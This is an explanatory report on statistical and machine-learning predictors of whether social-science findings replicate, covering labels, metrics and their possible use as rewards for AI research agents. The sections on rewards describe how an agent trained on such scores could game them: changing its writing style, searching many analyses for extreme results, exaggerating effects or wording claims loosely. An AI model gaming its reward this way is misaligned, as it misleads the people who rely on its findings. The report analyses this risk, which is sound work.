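# Machine predictions of replicability as rewards for research claims

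## What a replication predictor is and why it might be used as a reward

A replication predictor is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely a research finding is to hold up if someone runs the study again on new data. It takes the text of a paper, or facts coded from the paper such as the sample size and the strength of the statistical result, and produces a confidence score from 0 to 1. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, built one of the first such models from the results of four replication projects in psychology and economics. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a much larger effort, the SCORE program, which began in 2019 and reported its main results in April 2026. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a public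 prediction competition in 2025.

Nearly all of this work concerns the social and behavioural sciences. Predicting replicability is appealing because it saves time and money. A score takes seconds, while a replication can take years. The score could therefore stand in for the replication wherever someone gives credit for research claims, including in the training of AI systems that do research.

### Claims and the ways to check them

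A research claim is one specific finding in a paper, together with the statistical result that supports it. A paper usually makes several. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) counted 3,066 claims in a subsample of 200 papers, or about 15 per paper. Roughly nine in ten of these claims were statistically significant. Predictors generally score only one claim from each paper.

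Suppose researchers claim that pupils who answer a short quiz after each lesson do better in the final exam than pupils who reread their notes. There are three ways to check this claim.

- A reproduction reruns the authors' own analysis on the authors' own data. It catches coding mistakes and misreported numbers.
- A robustness check keeps the data and tries other reasonable analyses, for instance leaving out pupils who missed many lessons.
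- A replication asks the same question of different data, here a new group of pupils.

Researchers have not always distinguished between these terms. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that several of the organisation's own "Reproducibility Projects" were replication projects, because they collected new data.

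*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports the results of SCORE, which ran all three kinds of check. Reproduction gave at least approximately the original result for 74% of 143 papers. In the robustness study, at least five analysts reanalyzed each of 100 papers, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, though only 34% came close to the original effect size. Replication succeeded for 49% of 164 papers. The measures were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

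This matters because reproduction is the check that machines can most easily take over. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse the original data from 180 published studies and compared the results with the published findings. Replication needs data that the original study didn't use, and often someone has to collect them.

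Even a perfect replication predictor could not reliably tell whether a claim is true. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can reach the same wrong conclusion because they share a confound or a faulty measure. If teachers who like quizzes are also better teachers, the claim that quizzes help may replicate in many schools even if the quizzes have no effect. A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim wrong either, since the new study can miss a real effect by chance.

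### Where the labels come from

A replication predictor learns from published claims that researchers have already tried to replicate. Each claim has a replication label of success or failure, usually based on whether the new study found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. Almost all labels come from large projects in which many teams replicate a set of published claims under a common protocol. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained their system on 402 outcomes, a typical number. Five earlier projects, including the Reproducibility Project: Psychology and the two Many Labs studies, supplied 313 of them, and SCORE supplied the other 89. Psychology and economics account for 351 of the 402 outcomes, while education accounts for five and public administration for one.

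The numbers are small because each label is expensive. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. By 2020 it had finished 50 experiments from 23 papers, as Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail in its original paper for the team to write a protocol without asking the authors. IFP's policy analysis *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) estimates that the project cost an average of $52,574 per paper, or about $75,000 including donated materials and administration. Survey experiments are surely cheaper than mouse studies, but SCORE had similar attrition. From 1,500 eligible papers, teams started replications of 198 and completed 164.

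Which papers were replicated depended largely on feasibility. Tyner and colleagues name this as the main selection effect in their sample, and say that findings from hard-to-repeat studies could plausibly replicate more often than the rest, less often, or about as often. A predictor trained on such replication results has therefore been trained mostly on studies that were feasible to repeat.

### Measuring a predictor on ten claims

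Developers fit a predictor on one set of labelled claims, the training set, and then test it on claims it was not fitted on, the held-out test set. A model tested on its own training set could score perfectly by memorising the answers. Chakravorti and colleagues held out 30 SCORE claims, whose outcomes were still unpublished when they ran their experiments, so that the human participants could not look up the results.

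Suppose a held-out test of ten invented claims gives these results.

| Claim | Confidence score | Replicated? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.80 | yes | 0.04 |
| C | 0.70 | no | 0.49 |
| D | 0.65 | yes | 0.12 |
| E | 0.60 | no | 0.36 |
| F | 0.45 | no | 0.20 |
| G | 0.40 | yes | 0.36 |
| H | 0.30 | no | 0.09 |
| I | 0.20 | no | 0.04 |
| J | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |

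Four of the ten claims replicated, so the base rate is 40%.

**Accuracy** is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. If a score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success, the predictor is wrong about C, E and G and right about the other seven, so its accuracy is 70%. That is only 10 percentage points higher than the accuracy of answering "no" every time. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) describes a machine-learning model that used laypeople's forecasts for 89 psychology studies. Its accuracy was not significantly different from the 59% that comes from always predicting failure.

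**AUC** (area under the curve) depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen replicated claim scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B outrank all six failures, D outranks five and G outranks three, so the predictor orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The model built on laypeople's forecasts reached about 0.6, so its scores contained some information about which claims replicate, though its accuracy barely reflected this.

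The **Brier score** is the average of the last column, which shows the squared gap between the score and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and here it is 0.17. A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is always off by 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. That makes 0.25 the baseline for a predictor with no information. Someone who knew only the base rate could do slightly better by answering 0.4 throughout, for a Brier score of 0.24.

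A good Brier score depends on both discrimination and calibration. **Discrimination**, which AUC measures, is how well the scores separate claims that replicate from claims that do not. **Calibration** is how closely the scores match actual replication rates, so that about 70% of the claims with a score near 0.7 replicate. The invented predictor's scores are somewhat too high. Its top five scores average 0.73, but three of those five claims replicated (60%). Its bottom five average 0.29, and one replicated (20%).

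A predictor can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so AUC is still 0.83, but the Brier score worsens to 0.21 and accuracy falls to 60% because every claim is now below the cut-off. Answering 0.4 for every claim gives perfect calibration on this set but no discrimination. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* recommends assessing forecasts on both properties, in place of the ad hoc measures used in earlier work. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* does so by splitting the Brier score into calibration, resolution (which is closely related to discrimination) and the inherent uncertainty of the task. For a base rate *p*, the uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half the claims replicate. The rate in social science is almost exactly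 half, so knowing the base rate alone helps little.

Ten claims are also far too few to estimate AUC reliably. If claim G had failed to replicate and every score had stayed the same, AUC would have risen from 0.83 to 0.95. Real held-out sets contain from a few dozen to somewhat over a hundred claims, and at that size a difference of a few hundredths between two predictors is weak evidence that one is better.

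### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A research agent is an AI system that plans studies, runs them and writes up the claims. If the aim is findings that last, the natural reward is the result of a real replication. But that result arrives long after the agent has moved on to other work, and replicating every claim would be too expensive. A surrogate reward is a quickly available score used in place of such an outcome.

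The mismatch in speed is already visible in economics. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) studies the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, where agents built on language models write empirical papers on economic policy that compete in a tournament against papers by humans. In *Claude Code 35*, a post carried by Digital Humanities Now, an analyst who collected the project's output reports finding 651 papers, all written without human guidance. That is about four times the number of papers for which SCORE completed replications.

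Developers already use surrogate rewards for scientific impact, which is also slow to observe. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), one model learns from pairs of papers to pick the one with more citations, and its choices then serve as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) uses a similar method and reports that the model trained on the reward scored higher than its untrained and conventionally trained counterparts under every evaluator. The evaluators judged the ideas' likely impact, since new ideas have no citation record yet. A replication predictor could provide a reward in the same way, with the chance of replication in place of citations.

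Whether it is good enough depends on the job, and three jobs have come up that ask for very different things.

The least demanding use of a replication predictor is ranking papers for human attention. DARPA's *SCORE* page describes confidence scores as a guide to how far a reader in the Department of Defense should rely on a given finding, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes directing scrutiny to claims that are "important but uncertain". For this use, the order of the scores matters more than their calibration. Even modest skill can be useful. In IFP's model, replicating an ordinary biomedical paper with an 11% chance of being unreliable returns 0.16 times what the same money would return as new research, while replicating a highly cited paper with a one-in-three chance returns almost eight times as much, partly because of its citations. Mistakes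 also do less harm here, because a person looks at the paper next.

Using the score to decide on funding or publication is harder, because each decision concerns a single claim, and after a rejection nobody may learn that the score was wrong. A journal that rejected every claim scoring below 0.5 in the table would publish C and E, which failed to replicate, and reject G, which replicated. These decisions also require calibrated scores, since a fixed cut-off means little if the scores drift upwards. In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the Center for Open Science asks for Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before automated prediction can be a viable answer to the problem of research evaluation. The invented predictor meets that threshold and still gets three claims in ten wrong, which suggests that the threshold is lenient for decisions about single papers. Brian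 Nosek, the Center's director, told The New York Times (2026) of SCORE's machine predictions that "it would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own".

None of the measures above shows whether a predictor would stay accurate when used to train an agent, because they all describe performance on papers whose authors had never heard of it. An agent in training writes claim after claim, and the procedure reinforces whatever raised the score. The papers shaped by this process may look less and less like anything in the predictor's training set. Human authors would also adapt to a score that decided their funding, but they would do it more slowly and would be somewhat reluctant to write nonsense.

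A measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), and there is a specific reason to worry about this with replication predictors. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, reanalysed a predictor that uses the text of papers and found that its scores also track language style, which doesn't affect whether a finding replicates. An agent rewarded on such scores might therefore change its style, which is free, rather than pay for a larger sample.

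We need to know how accurate replication predictors are on claims they were not trained on, and whether an agent rewarded according to their predictions would learn to run better studies or to write papers that score well.

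## What counts as a successful replication

A replication predictor learns to reproduce its labels, so it matters how researchers decide that a replication succeeded. They have no agreed rule. Four criteria are in common use:

- The replication finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.
- The replicators themselves judge that they replicated the finding.
- The original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data.
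- The original and new results, averaged with more weight on the more precise study, show a significant effect.

These criteria can give different results for the same study. Suppose the original quiz experiment found a gain of 8 exam marks, with a standard error of 3 marks. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Three invented replications would fare as follows.

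| Replication result | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Significant, same direction? | Original within interval? | Pooled data significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 marks | 1.5 | 1.1 to 6.9 | yes | no | yes |
| 2.5 marks | 1.5 | −0.4 to 5.4 | no | no | yes |
| 5 marks | 4 | −2.8 to 12.8 | no | yes | yes |

The 4-mark replication confirms that quizzes help, but not that they help by 8 marks. The 5-mark replication has the estimate closest to the original, but it fails the significance test because the study was too small to rule out a gain of zero. All three replications pass the pooled test because it includes the original result. The table leaves out the replicators' verdict because they don't use a formula to reach it.

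### The same criteria in two large projects

The Open Science Collaboration (2015) applied all four criteria to 100 psychology replications in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. SCORE applied these four criteria and nine others to its 164 papers, and Tyner and colleagues report the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

| Criterion | Psychology project, 2015 | SCORE, 2026 |
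|---|---|---|
| Significant, same direction | 36% | 49% |
| Replicators' verdict | 39% | 51% |
| Original effect within replication's interval | 47% | 29% |
| Pooled data significant | 68% | 75% |

Each of the 2015 percentages is based on 75 to 100 studies, because some designs do not provide the statistics needed for a given calculation. In that project, 35 of the 97 positive findings replicated on the significance criterion, but about 89 would have if every original effect had been real and accurately measured.

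The replicators' verdict adds little to the significance test. In SCORE the two had a correlation of 0.98.

The interval criterion was easier to pass than the significance test in 2015, but in SCORE it was the hardest of all thirteen criteria. Sample size probably explains much of the change. The 2015 replications were only slightly larger than the originals, while in SCORE the median sample grew from 206 to 545. A larger sample gives a narrower interval, which is more likely to exclude an inflated original estimate. But it makes the significance test easier to pass, because even a small real effect is easier to detect. Whether a claim is labeled as replicated therefore depends partly on the replication's sample size.

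Some newer criteria take the precision of both studies into account. *Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (2022) bases one on an imaginary sceptic who believes the effect is close to zero. The analyst works out how firmly the sceptic must hold this belief to remain just unconvinced by the original study. The replication succeeds if its result conflicts strongly enough with that belief. *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size* (2020) shows that a larger replication needs a stronger test result to pass under this criterion, which makes it harder for a huge sample to turn a trivial effect into a success. In SCORE, this criterion gave a success rate of 49%, the same as the plain significance criterion.

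Across all thirteen criteria, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, and the median correlation between two criteria was 0.51. The success rate on significance rose to 55% when Tyner and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the 274 claims instead of to each paper.

Replications look less successful when judged by effect size than by most of these success rates. On the correlation scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the median effect in SCORE was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of papers. In about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect with a pattern opposite to the original.

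### The ceiling on accuracy

Most predictors use the significance criterion, and chance affects whether a replication passes it. Even a model that correctly identified every real effect would therefore mispredict some replications.

Suppose a share *q* of the claims in a set describe real effects, and replications have a power of 0.9, meaning that they detect a real effect nine times in ten. Where there is no effect, a replication still gives a significant result in the expected direction 2.5% of the time, which is half of the usual 5% false-positive rate. The share of successful replications is then

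0.9*q* + 0.025(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.55 this comes to 0.51, close to the rate in SCORE. A model that correctly identified every real effect would predict success for those and failure for the rest. Its predictions would be correct for 90% of the real effects and 97.5% of the others, giving an accuracy of 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.975, or about 93%. Its best possible confidence scores would be 0.9 and 0.025, which give a Brier score of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.93.

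Altmejd and colleagues put the ceiling lower, "probably also below 90%". They imagine a set in which every effect is real and every test has 90% power, so a perfect model would be right 90% of the time. Adding claims with no effect raises the ceiling, because those fail to replicate more predictably than real effects succeed. Their own model, which is 69% accurate, looks better against a ceiling of 90%, because it is 48% of the way from guessing to that ceiling but only 38% of the way to perfection.

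Their lower estimate may still be nearer the truth, because a power of 0.9 is optimistic. Replicators calculate power using the effect size that the original study reported, which is usually too large. Median power in SCORE was 99.6% by this calculation, but if the true effect is half the reported one, the same replication has a power of only about 64%. If replications of every real effect in SCORE had that power, about three-quarters of the claims would have to be real to produce a success rate of 49%. A model that identified the real claims perfectly would then predict replication results correctly only a little over 70% of the time. Its Brier score would be 0.18, barely better than the Center for Open Science's target of 0.20 for automated prediction.

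This case is deliberately pessimistic. Actual claims mix strong effects with weak ones, and a good model would tell them apart. Still, the case shows that a predictor with 70% accuracy could be far below the ceiling or close to it. Repeated replications of the same claims would help determine which, since they show how often two replications agree, but SCORE has more than one replication for only 18 of its 274 claims.

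### How researchers choose the claims

For the 2015 project, the Open Science Collaboration started from the 488 articles that three psychology journals published in 2008. Coordinators offered 158 of these to replication teams, in batches to limit cherry-picking, and the teams chose 111. The remaining articles often required macaques, people with autism, eye trackers or brain scanners. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in the article, on the view that the first is often preliminary. It then tested one key result, which wasn't necessarily central to the article.

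SCORE began with a stratified random sample of 3,900 papers, but some replications weren't feasible, which changed the mix of disciplines. Psychology's share rose from 25% of eligible papers to 35% of completed replications, while political science's fell from 14% to 9%. This may not have changed the overall success rate much, since Tyner and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines. However, some of their groups were very small (education had 13 papers).

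Nearly all the claims are positive, which is a more serious problem for a predictor. SCORE excluded claims of no effect, and the 2015 project included only three. A model trained on these labels has almost no basis for scoring an agent's report that a treatment has no effect, however careful the study.

A predictor trained on published papers also learns how far to trust results that were selected for significance. Journals prefer significant findings, and authors know it, so a published result that only just reaches significance often did so by chance. The same result deserves more trust if it comes from an agent that reports every test it runs, and less if the agent ran five hundred analyses and reported the best. The predictor would discount both equally unless it could see how the agent had worked.

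Finally, the model can learn from the topic. In the 2015 project, 14 of 55 social psychology effects replicated by the significance criterion, against 21 of 42 in cognitive psychology. A model that recognised only the subfield would therefore have some skill at predicting replication, but its score would be of little help in judging whether one social psychology study was better than another. Altmejd and colleagues, whose training data included this project, warn that their sample does not represent experimental social science and call for more replications, preferably of randomly selected studies.

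### Lee's objection to the word "replicability"

The philosopher Carole Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, argues that developers stretch these labels beyond the purpose they suit. Her example is a 2020 model by Yang, Youyou and Uzzi that reads the text of papers. The argument has five steps:

1. A measure is reliable for a particular purpose, not in general. One price index may be right for updating pensions and another for estimating basic living costs.
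2. Yang and colleagues trained their model on the replicators' verdicts, which in practice meant a significant effect in the same direction. That label suits the question of whether a second study got the same result.
3. How much confidence a claim deserves is a different question, and the pooled evidence answers it better.
4. The developers described what their model predicts as "replicability", a broader word that covers both questions.
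5. They then recommended the model for judging confidence in findings, a purpose for which their label is not reliable.

Lee calls this "inference by false ascent", borrowing the term from earlier philosophers of science. The journal impact factor similarly began as an aid for librarians deciding which journals to buy, became a measure of "scientific impact", and ended up as a way to judge individual articles and authors. Lee also suggests that the developers chose the replicators' verdict as their label because they put the size of the dataset before its fit to the purpose. Every replication project reported that verdict, so using it allowed them to assemble 413 studies.

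The third step is the weakest. Lee draws it from critics including Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), whose *What does research reproducibility mean?* discusses the misunderstandings that arise when people use reproducibility as a surrogate for truth. A small replication can fail on significance and still support the original claim, as the 5-mark replication does. But pooling counts the original study in full, and the original estimate is probably inflated. Lee considers this reply and leaves it for scientists to argue out, but Tyner and colleagues suggest that pooling might be useful only when it is safe to assume no selection or publication bias. That assumption is hard to defend when about nine in ten published claims are significant.

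Lee's conclusion doesn't depend on pooling, though, and effect size is a better argument for it. A ministry deciding whether to pay for quizzes in every school needs to know whether the gain is 8 marks or 3. A predictor trained on significance can't provide that information, whatever its developers call the score.

The narrow label is still largely good enough for ranking. If the original result was significant, any replication that succeeds on significance also passes the pooled test. The 36% of studies that passed on significance in 2015 therefore belong to the 68% that passed when pooled. If the two percentages covered the same studies, a predictor that identified the 36% perfectly and ranked the rest at random would have an AUC of about 0.76 on the pooled label, which is useful for deciding which papers to check. Lee expects a model trained on a label with a 39% success rate to be unreliable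 for one with a 68% rate. That gap would badly miscalibrate the scores, but the ranking can still be useful.

A ranking based on significance also works fairly well for relative effect size, which is the replication effect divided by the original one. In the data of Altmejd and colleagues, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with success on significance. The ranking works poorly for the interval criteria, which had a median correlation of only 0.35 with the other measures in SCORE.

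### What each criterion would pay for

Training would push a research agent toward whichever criterion determined its reward. Suppose the reward came from actual replications, so that predictor errors couldn't affect it.

Under the significance criterion, the agent would get the highest rewards for claiming effects that are large and certain. This encourages it to avoid flukes, as intended, but also to make obvious claims, such as that pupils who attend lessons do better than pupils who don't. The criterion also wouldn't penalize exaggeration. An agent that claimed an effect of 8 marks when the truth was 4 would still get the full reward as long as the replication detected the smaller effect.

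The interval criterion would penalise that exaggeration. An agent could do well by running larger studies and reporting effect sizes honestly. But it could also do well by choosing questions that are hard to replicate precisely because outcomes are noisy or participants are difficult to recruit. The replication's interval would then be wide, and a wide interval contains almost any original estimate.

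Pooling the original and replication data would be the worst choice, because the agent produces half of the evidence that decides its own reward. Suppose there is no real effect, but the agent tries many analyses until one gives an effect four standard errors from zero. If the replication is the same size as the original, the pooled result will still be significant 89% of the time, so the agent would learn to search for extreme results.

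If replicators kept judging success as they did in SCORE, rewarding their judgment would amount to rewarding statistical significance. But it would give the agent a reason to word its claims loosely, because a claim like "quizzes can support learning" is easier to confirm than one that states a specific gain in exam marks.

A stricter reward could require both a significant replication and an original estimate within the replication's interval. This would remove the reward for exaggerated effects and for many imprecise replications, though obvious claims would still earn it. It would also leave few successes to learn from, because at most 29% of the SCORE papers for which both criteria could be calculated would pass.

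## Predictors built on reported statistics and study features

The simplest replication predictor uses one number from the paper, the p-value. This is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there were no real effect. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four replication projects. About 74% of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, against about 28% of the rest.

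These rates imply that a rule predicting success when the p-value is 0.005 or less, and failure otherwise, would have been right about 73% of the time. Researchers who bet on the same findings in prediction markets did only as well, even though they had the papers and the replication plans. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the final price serves as an estimate of the probability that it will.

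### From a p-value to a replication probability

The invented quiz experiment found a gain of 8 marks with a standard error of 3. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-value of 2.67, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. Suppose the true gain is only 4 marks, and the replicators test four times as many pupils, which halves the standard error to 1.5. The replication succeeds if its estimate is above 1.96 × 1.5, or 2.9 marks. Estimates scatter around the true gain, and 76% of them are above 2.9.

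More generally, let the true effect be a fraction *s* of the reported one, and let the replication have *m* times the original sample. The probability of success is then

Φ(*s*√*m* · *z* − 1.96),

where *z* is the original z-value and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With *s* = ½ and *m* = 4, the larger sample exactly makes up for the smaller effect. A result at p = 0.049 replicates about 50% of the time, and one at p = 0.001 about 91% of the time. Without the larger sample, the figures would be 16% and 38%.

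*Replications in Comparative Cognition* gives a different argument for the same 50%. If the original estimate equals the true effect and is only just significant, half of all replications with the same sample size will produce a smaller estimate and miss the significance threshold.

The calculation assumes that the reported effect is twice the true one whatever the p-value, that both studies measure the same underlying effect, and that the authors chose their analysis before seeing the data. The first assumption is clearly unrealistic, because results that barely reach significance tend to be more exaggerated than results at p = 0.001.

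A better calculation averages over all the true effects that could have produced the result, which requires knowing how common large and small effects are. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) estimated this for medicine from 45,955 studies in the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those from the simple calculation and from one that treats all true effects as equally common.

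| Original p-value | True effect halved, sample four times as large | Same-sized replication, all effects equally common | Same-sized replication, effects as in Cochrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.005 | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 83% | 64% |

Treating all effect sizes as equally common greatly overstates how common very large effects are in medicine. According to the Cochrane figures, replicators would need 16 times the original sample for an 80% chance of confirming a result with an original p-value of 0.05, but only about twice the sample if the original p-value was 0.001.

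The probabilities are lower still in the social sciences. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a replication with the same sample size as the original succeeds 10% to 25% of the time when the original result has p = 0.05, depending on the field. Even in experimental economics, the field with the highest probabilities, a finding needs a p-value below 0.00006 for an 80% chance of replicating. Only about one in six findings in their sample met that threshold.

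### What selective reporting does to the calculation

Vu and Faridani write the probability of success, given an original z-value of *x*, as

∫ Φ(*z* − 1.96) φ(*x* − *z*) π(*z*) d*z* ÷ ∫ φ(*x* − *z*) π(*z*) d*z*.

*z* is now the true effect, measured in standard errors, and φ is the height of the bell curve. π(*z*) describes how common each true effect is among the studies researchers run, treating positive and negative effects alike. The formula averages the power of a same-sized replication over all true effects, giving more weight to those that are more common and more likely to produce *x*.

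The formula has no term for publication bias. Suppose journals print every result at p = 0.01 but only one in ten at p = 0.2. Readers then see too many results at 0.01, but the share of those results that reflect real effects is the same as if journals printed everything. Vu and Faridani prove that this holds for any publication rule that depends only on the size of the p-value and gives every result some chance of being published.

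The proof doesn't cover researchers who try several analyses of the same data and report the best, because their result is no longer a single draw around the true effect. If there is no effect and someone runs 500 independent analyses, the chance that at least one gives p ≤ 0.001 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. A replication of that result would succeed 2.5% of the time rather than 91%. Analyses of one dataset overlap, so the real chance of getting such a result is lower than 39%.

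*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives a less pessimistic account. Its framework starts from the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the power of the original studies and their false-positive rate. Searching for significance does the most damage when few of the tested hypotheses are true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose trying extra analyses raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% but also raises power from 80% to 90%. The share of significant results that are real then falls from 94% to 90% if half the tested hypotheses are true, and from 64% to 50% if one in ten is true.

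### Forecasts that use no past replications

In *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, Pawel and Held predicted the results of four replication projects from the original effect estimates and the sample sizes of the original and replication studies. They did not fit their models to past replication outcomes, so they did not need to hold out data. Their naive model uses the original estimate unadjusted, while their full model makes two corrections.

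- It shrinks the original estimate towards zero, and shrinks weak results more. In its basic form it multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/*z*², where *z* is again the original z-value. This removes 26% of an effect reported at p = 0.049 but only 9% of one reported at p = 0.001.
- It allows the true effect to differ between the two studies, for instance because the participants differ. One original study gives no information about the size of this difference, so Pawel and Held fixed it at a plausible value. The model in *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) uses the unit-level data from both studies, but that requires the replication to have taken place already.

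| Project | Replications | Significant | Expected, naive model | Expected, full model | Brier score, naive | Brier score, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 73 | 24 | 55.4 | 45.9 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Experimental philosophy | 31 | 23 | 27.8 | 24.1 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

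The corrections improved the Brier score in every project, but in psychology and social science it stayed worse than the no-information baseline of 0.25. The psychology forecasts ranked the studies reasonably well, with an AUC of about 0.7, but they were much too high, so the formula shrinks the estimates too little.

Vu and Faridani shrink more heavily because they estimate the distribution of true effects in each field. They report a lower squared error than prediction markets and no significant miscalibration, though with so few replications, only severe miscalibration would have been detected. Their method cannot have ranked the *Nature* and *Science* papers better than the market did, because the market priced every finding that replicated above every finding that failed.

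### A random forest trained on 131 study pairs

Altmejd and colleagues instead used past replications to estimate how much each feature of a study matters. They drew on four projects covering 144 effects: 100 from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, 26 from two Many Labs projects and 18 from experimental economics. After they dropped cases with missing values, 131 pairs of original and replication studies remained, and the original result had replicated in 56 of them.

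They coded as many features of each pair as they could, without requiring a theoretical reason to include any of them. The features included the original sample size, effect size and p-value, whether the claim concerned an interaction, how participants were paid, the paper's length and citations, and the number, seniority and gender of its authors. They also included facts about the planned replication, such as whether it took place in the same country as the original.

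Their best model was a random forest of 1,001 decision trees. A decision tree repeatedly splits claims into groups, for example first by whether the sample is larger than 100 and then by whether the claim is an interaction. It predicts the outcome for a new claim from the training claims in the same final group. A single tree can easily fit quirks of the training data, so a random forest fits many trees on random subsets of the features and averages their predictions.

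With only 131 pairs, the researchers could not afford to set aside a large test set. They used nested cross-validation:

1. Split the pairs at random into five parts and set one part aside.
2. Split the remaining data into ten, and repeatedly fit the model on nine tenths and check it on the last tenth, to choose its settings.
3. Refit the model with the best settings on all four parts, and test it on the part set aside.
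4. Do the same for each of the five parts, then reshuffle and start again, until there are 100 test results.

This keeps the choice of settings separate from the test. But the researchers also used the test results to choose the random forest over other kinds of model, which they acknowledge may have made its performance look slightly better than it is.

The model's median AUC was 0.79 and its accuracy was about 70%, compared with 57% for always predicting that a replication would fail. It correctly predicted 80% of the failed replications but only 56% of the successful ones.

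Most of this skill came from the reported statistics. A model that used only the original effect size and p-value did somewhat worse than the full forest, and about as well as a linear model with every feature, which had an AUC of 0.72. The other features therefore added perhaps 0.07 to the forest's AUC, which is not much on so little data. Removing the discipline labels made almost no difference, but the remaining features still carried some information about discipline, because social psychology studies had smaller effects than cognitive psychology studies and tested interactions more often (44% against 27%).

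The trees in Altmejd and colleagues' model used post-hoc power, the p-value and the effect size more often than any other features. Post-hoc power is the power a study would have if its own estimate were exactly right. It can be calculated from the p-value, so it adds no information beyond it. In a linear analysis, replication was also less likely for longer papers, papers with more authors and studies that gave participants no performance incentives.

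Another of the ten most important features was whether the claim was an interaction, meaning that one variable changes the effect of another, for example that quizzes help weak pupils more than strong ones. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Part of the reason is that interactions are harder to detect. If the quiz experiment split its pupils into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' gains would be 6 marks, compared with 3 for the main effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect would therefore take four times as many pupils. Another possible reason is that researchers who don't find the effect they hoped for look for a subgroup that shows it. The replications may also have had too little power to detect interactions, so some of the 33 that failed to replicate may be real.

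The researchers trained a second random forest to predict relative effect size instead of success or failure. In cross-validation, it explained only 19% of the variation in relative effect size, and in a later test on new papers it explained 7%. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* (Heyard and Held, 2025) proposes a regression that separates features linked to a larger average drop in effect size from features linked to a less predictable drop.

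### The test on 21 new papers

Altmejd and colleagues registered their model's predictions before the Social Sciences Replication Project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The model was right about 15 of the 21 (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. This is reassuringly close to its cross-validated performance, but 21 papers are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 86%. Someone who predicted that every experiment would replicate would have been right 13 times (62%), and a predictor with an underlying accuracy of 62% would get 15 or more right about one time in four.

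The model was less accurate than human forecasters. Its mean absolute error (the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) was 0.43, compared with 0.35 for a survey of researchers and 0.30 for a prediction market. Answering 0.5 every time gives an error of 0.50. At a cut-off of 0.5, the results of Gordon and colleagues imply that the market correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes.

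The market's error was significantly lower than the model's (p = 0.012), so the market probably did do better on these papers. When the two disagreed, the model had often wrongly predicted failure, perhaps because only 43% of its training claims had replicated, compared with 62% of the new ones. It isn't clear that markets are better in general. On 55 training claims with market prices, the market was right 65.5% of the time and the model did slightly better. All 21 new papers also came from two journals that favour novel results, and they were replicated with larger samples than most of the training claims.

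### Biomedical research

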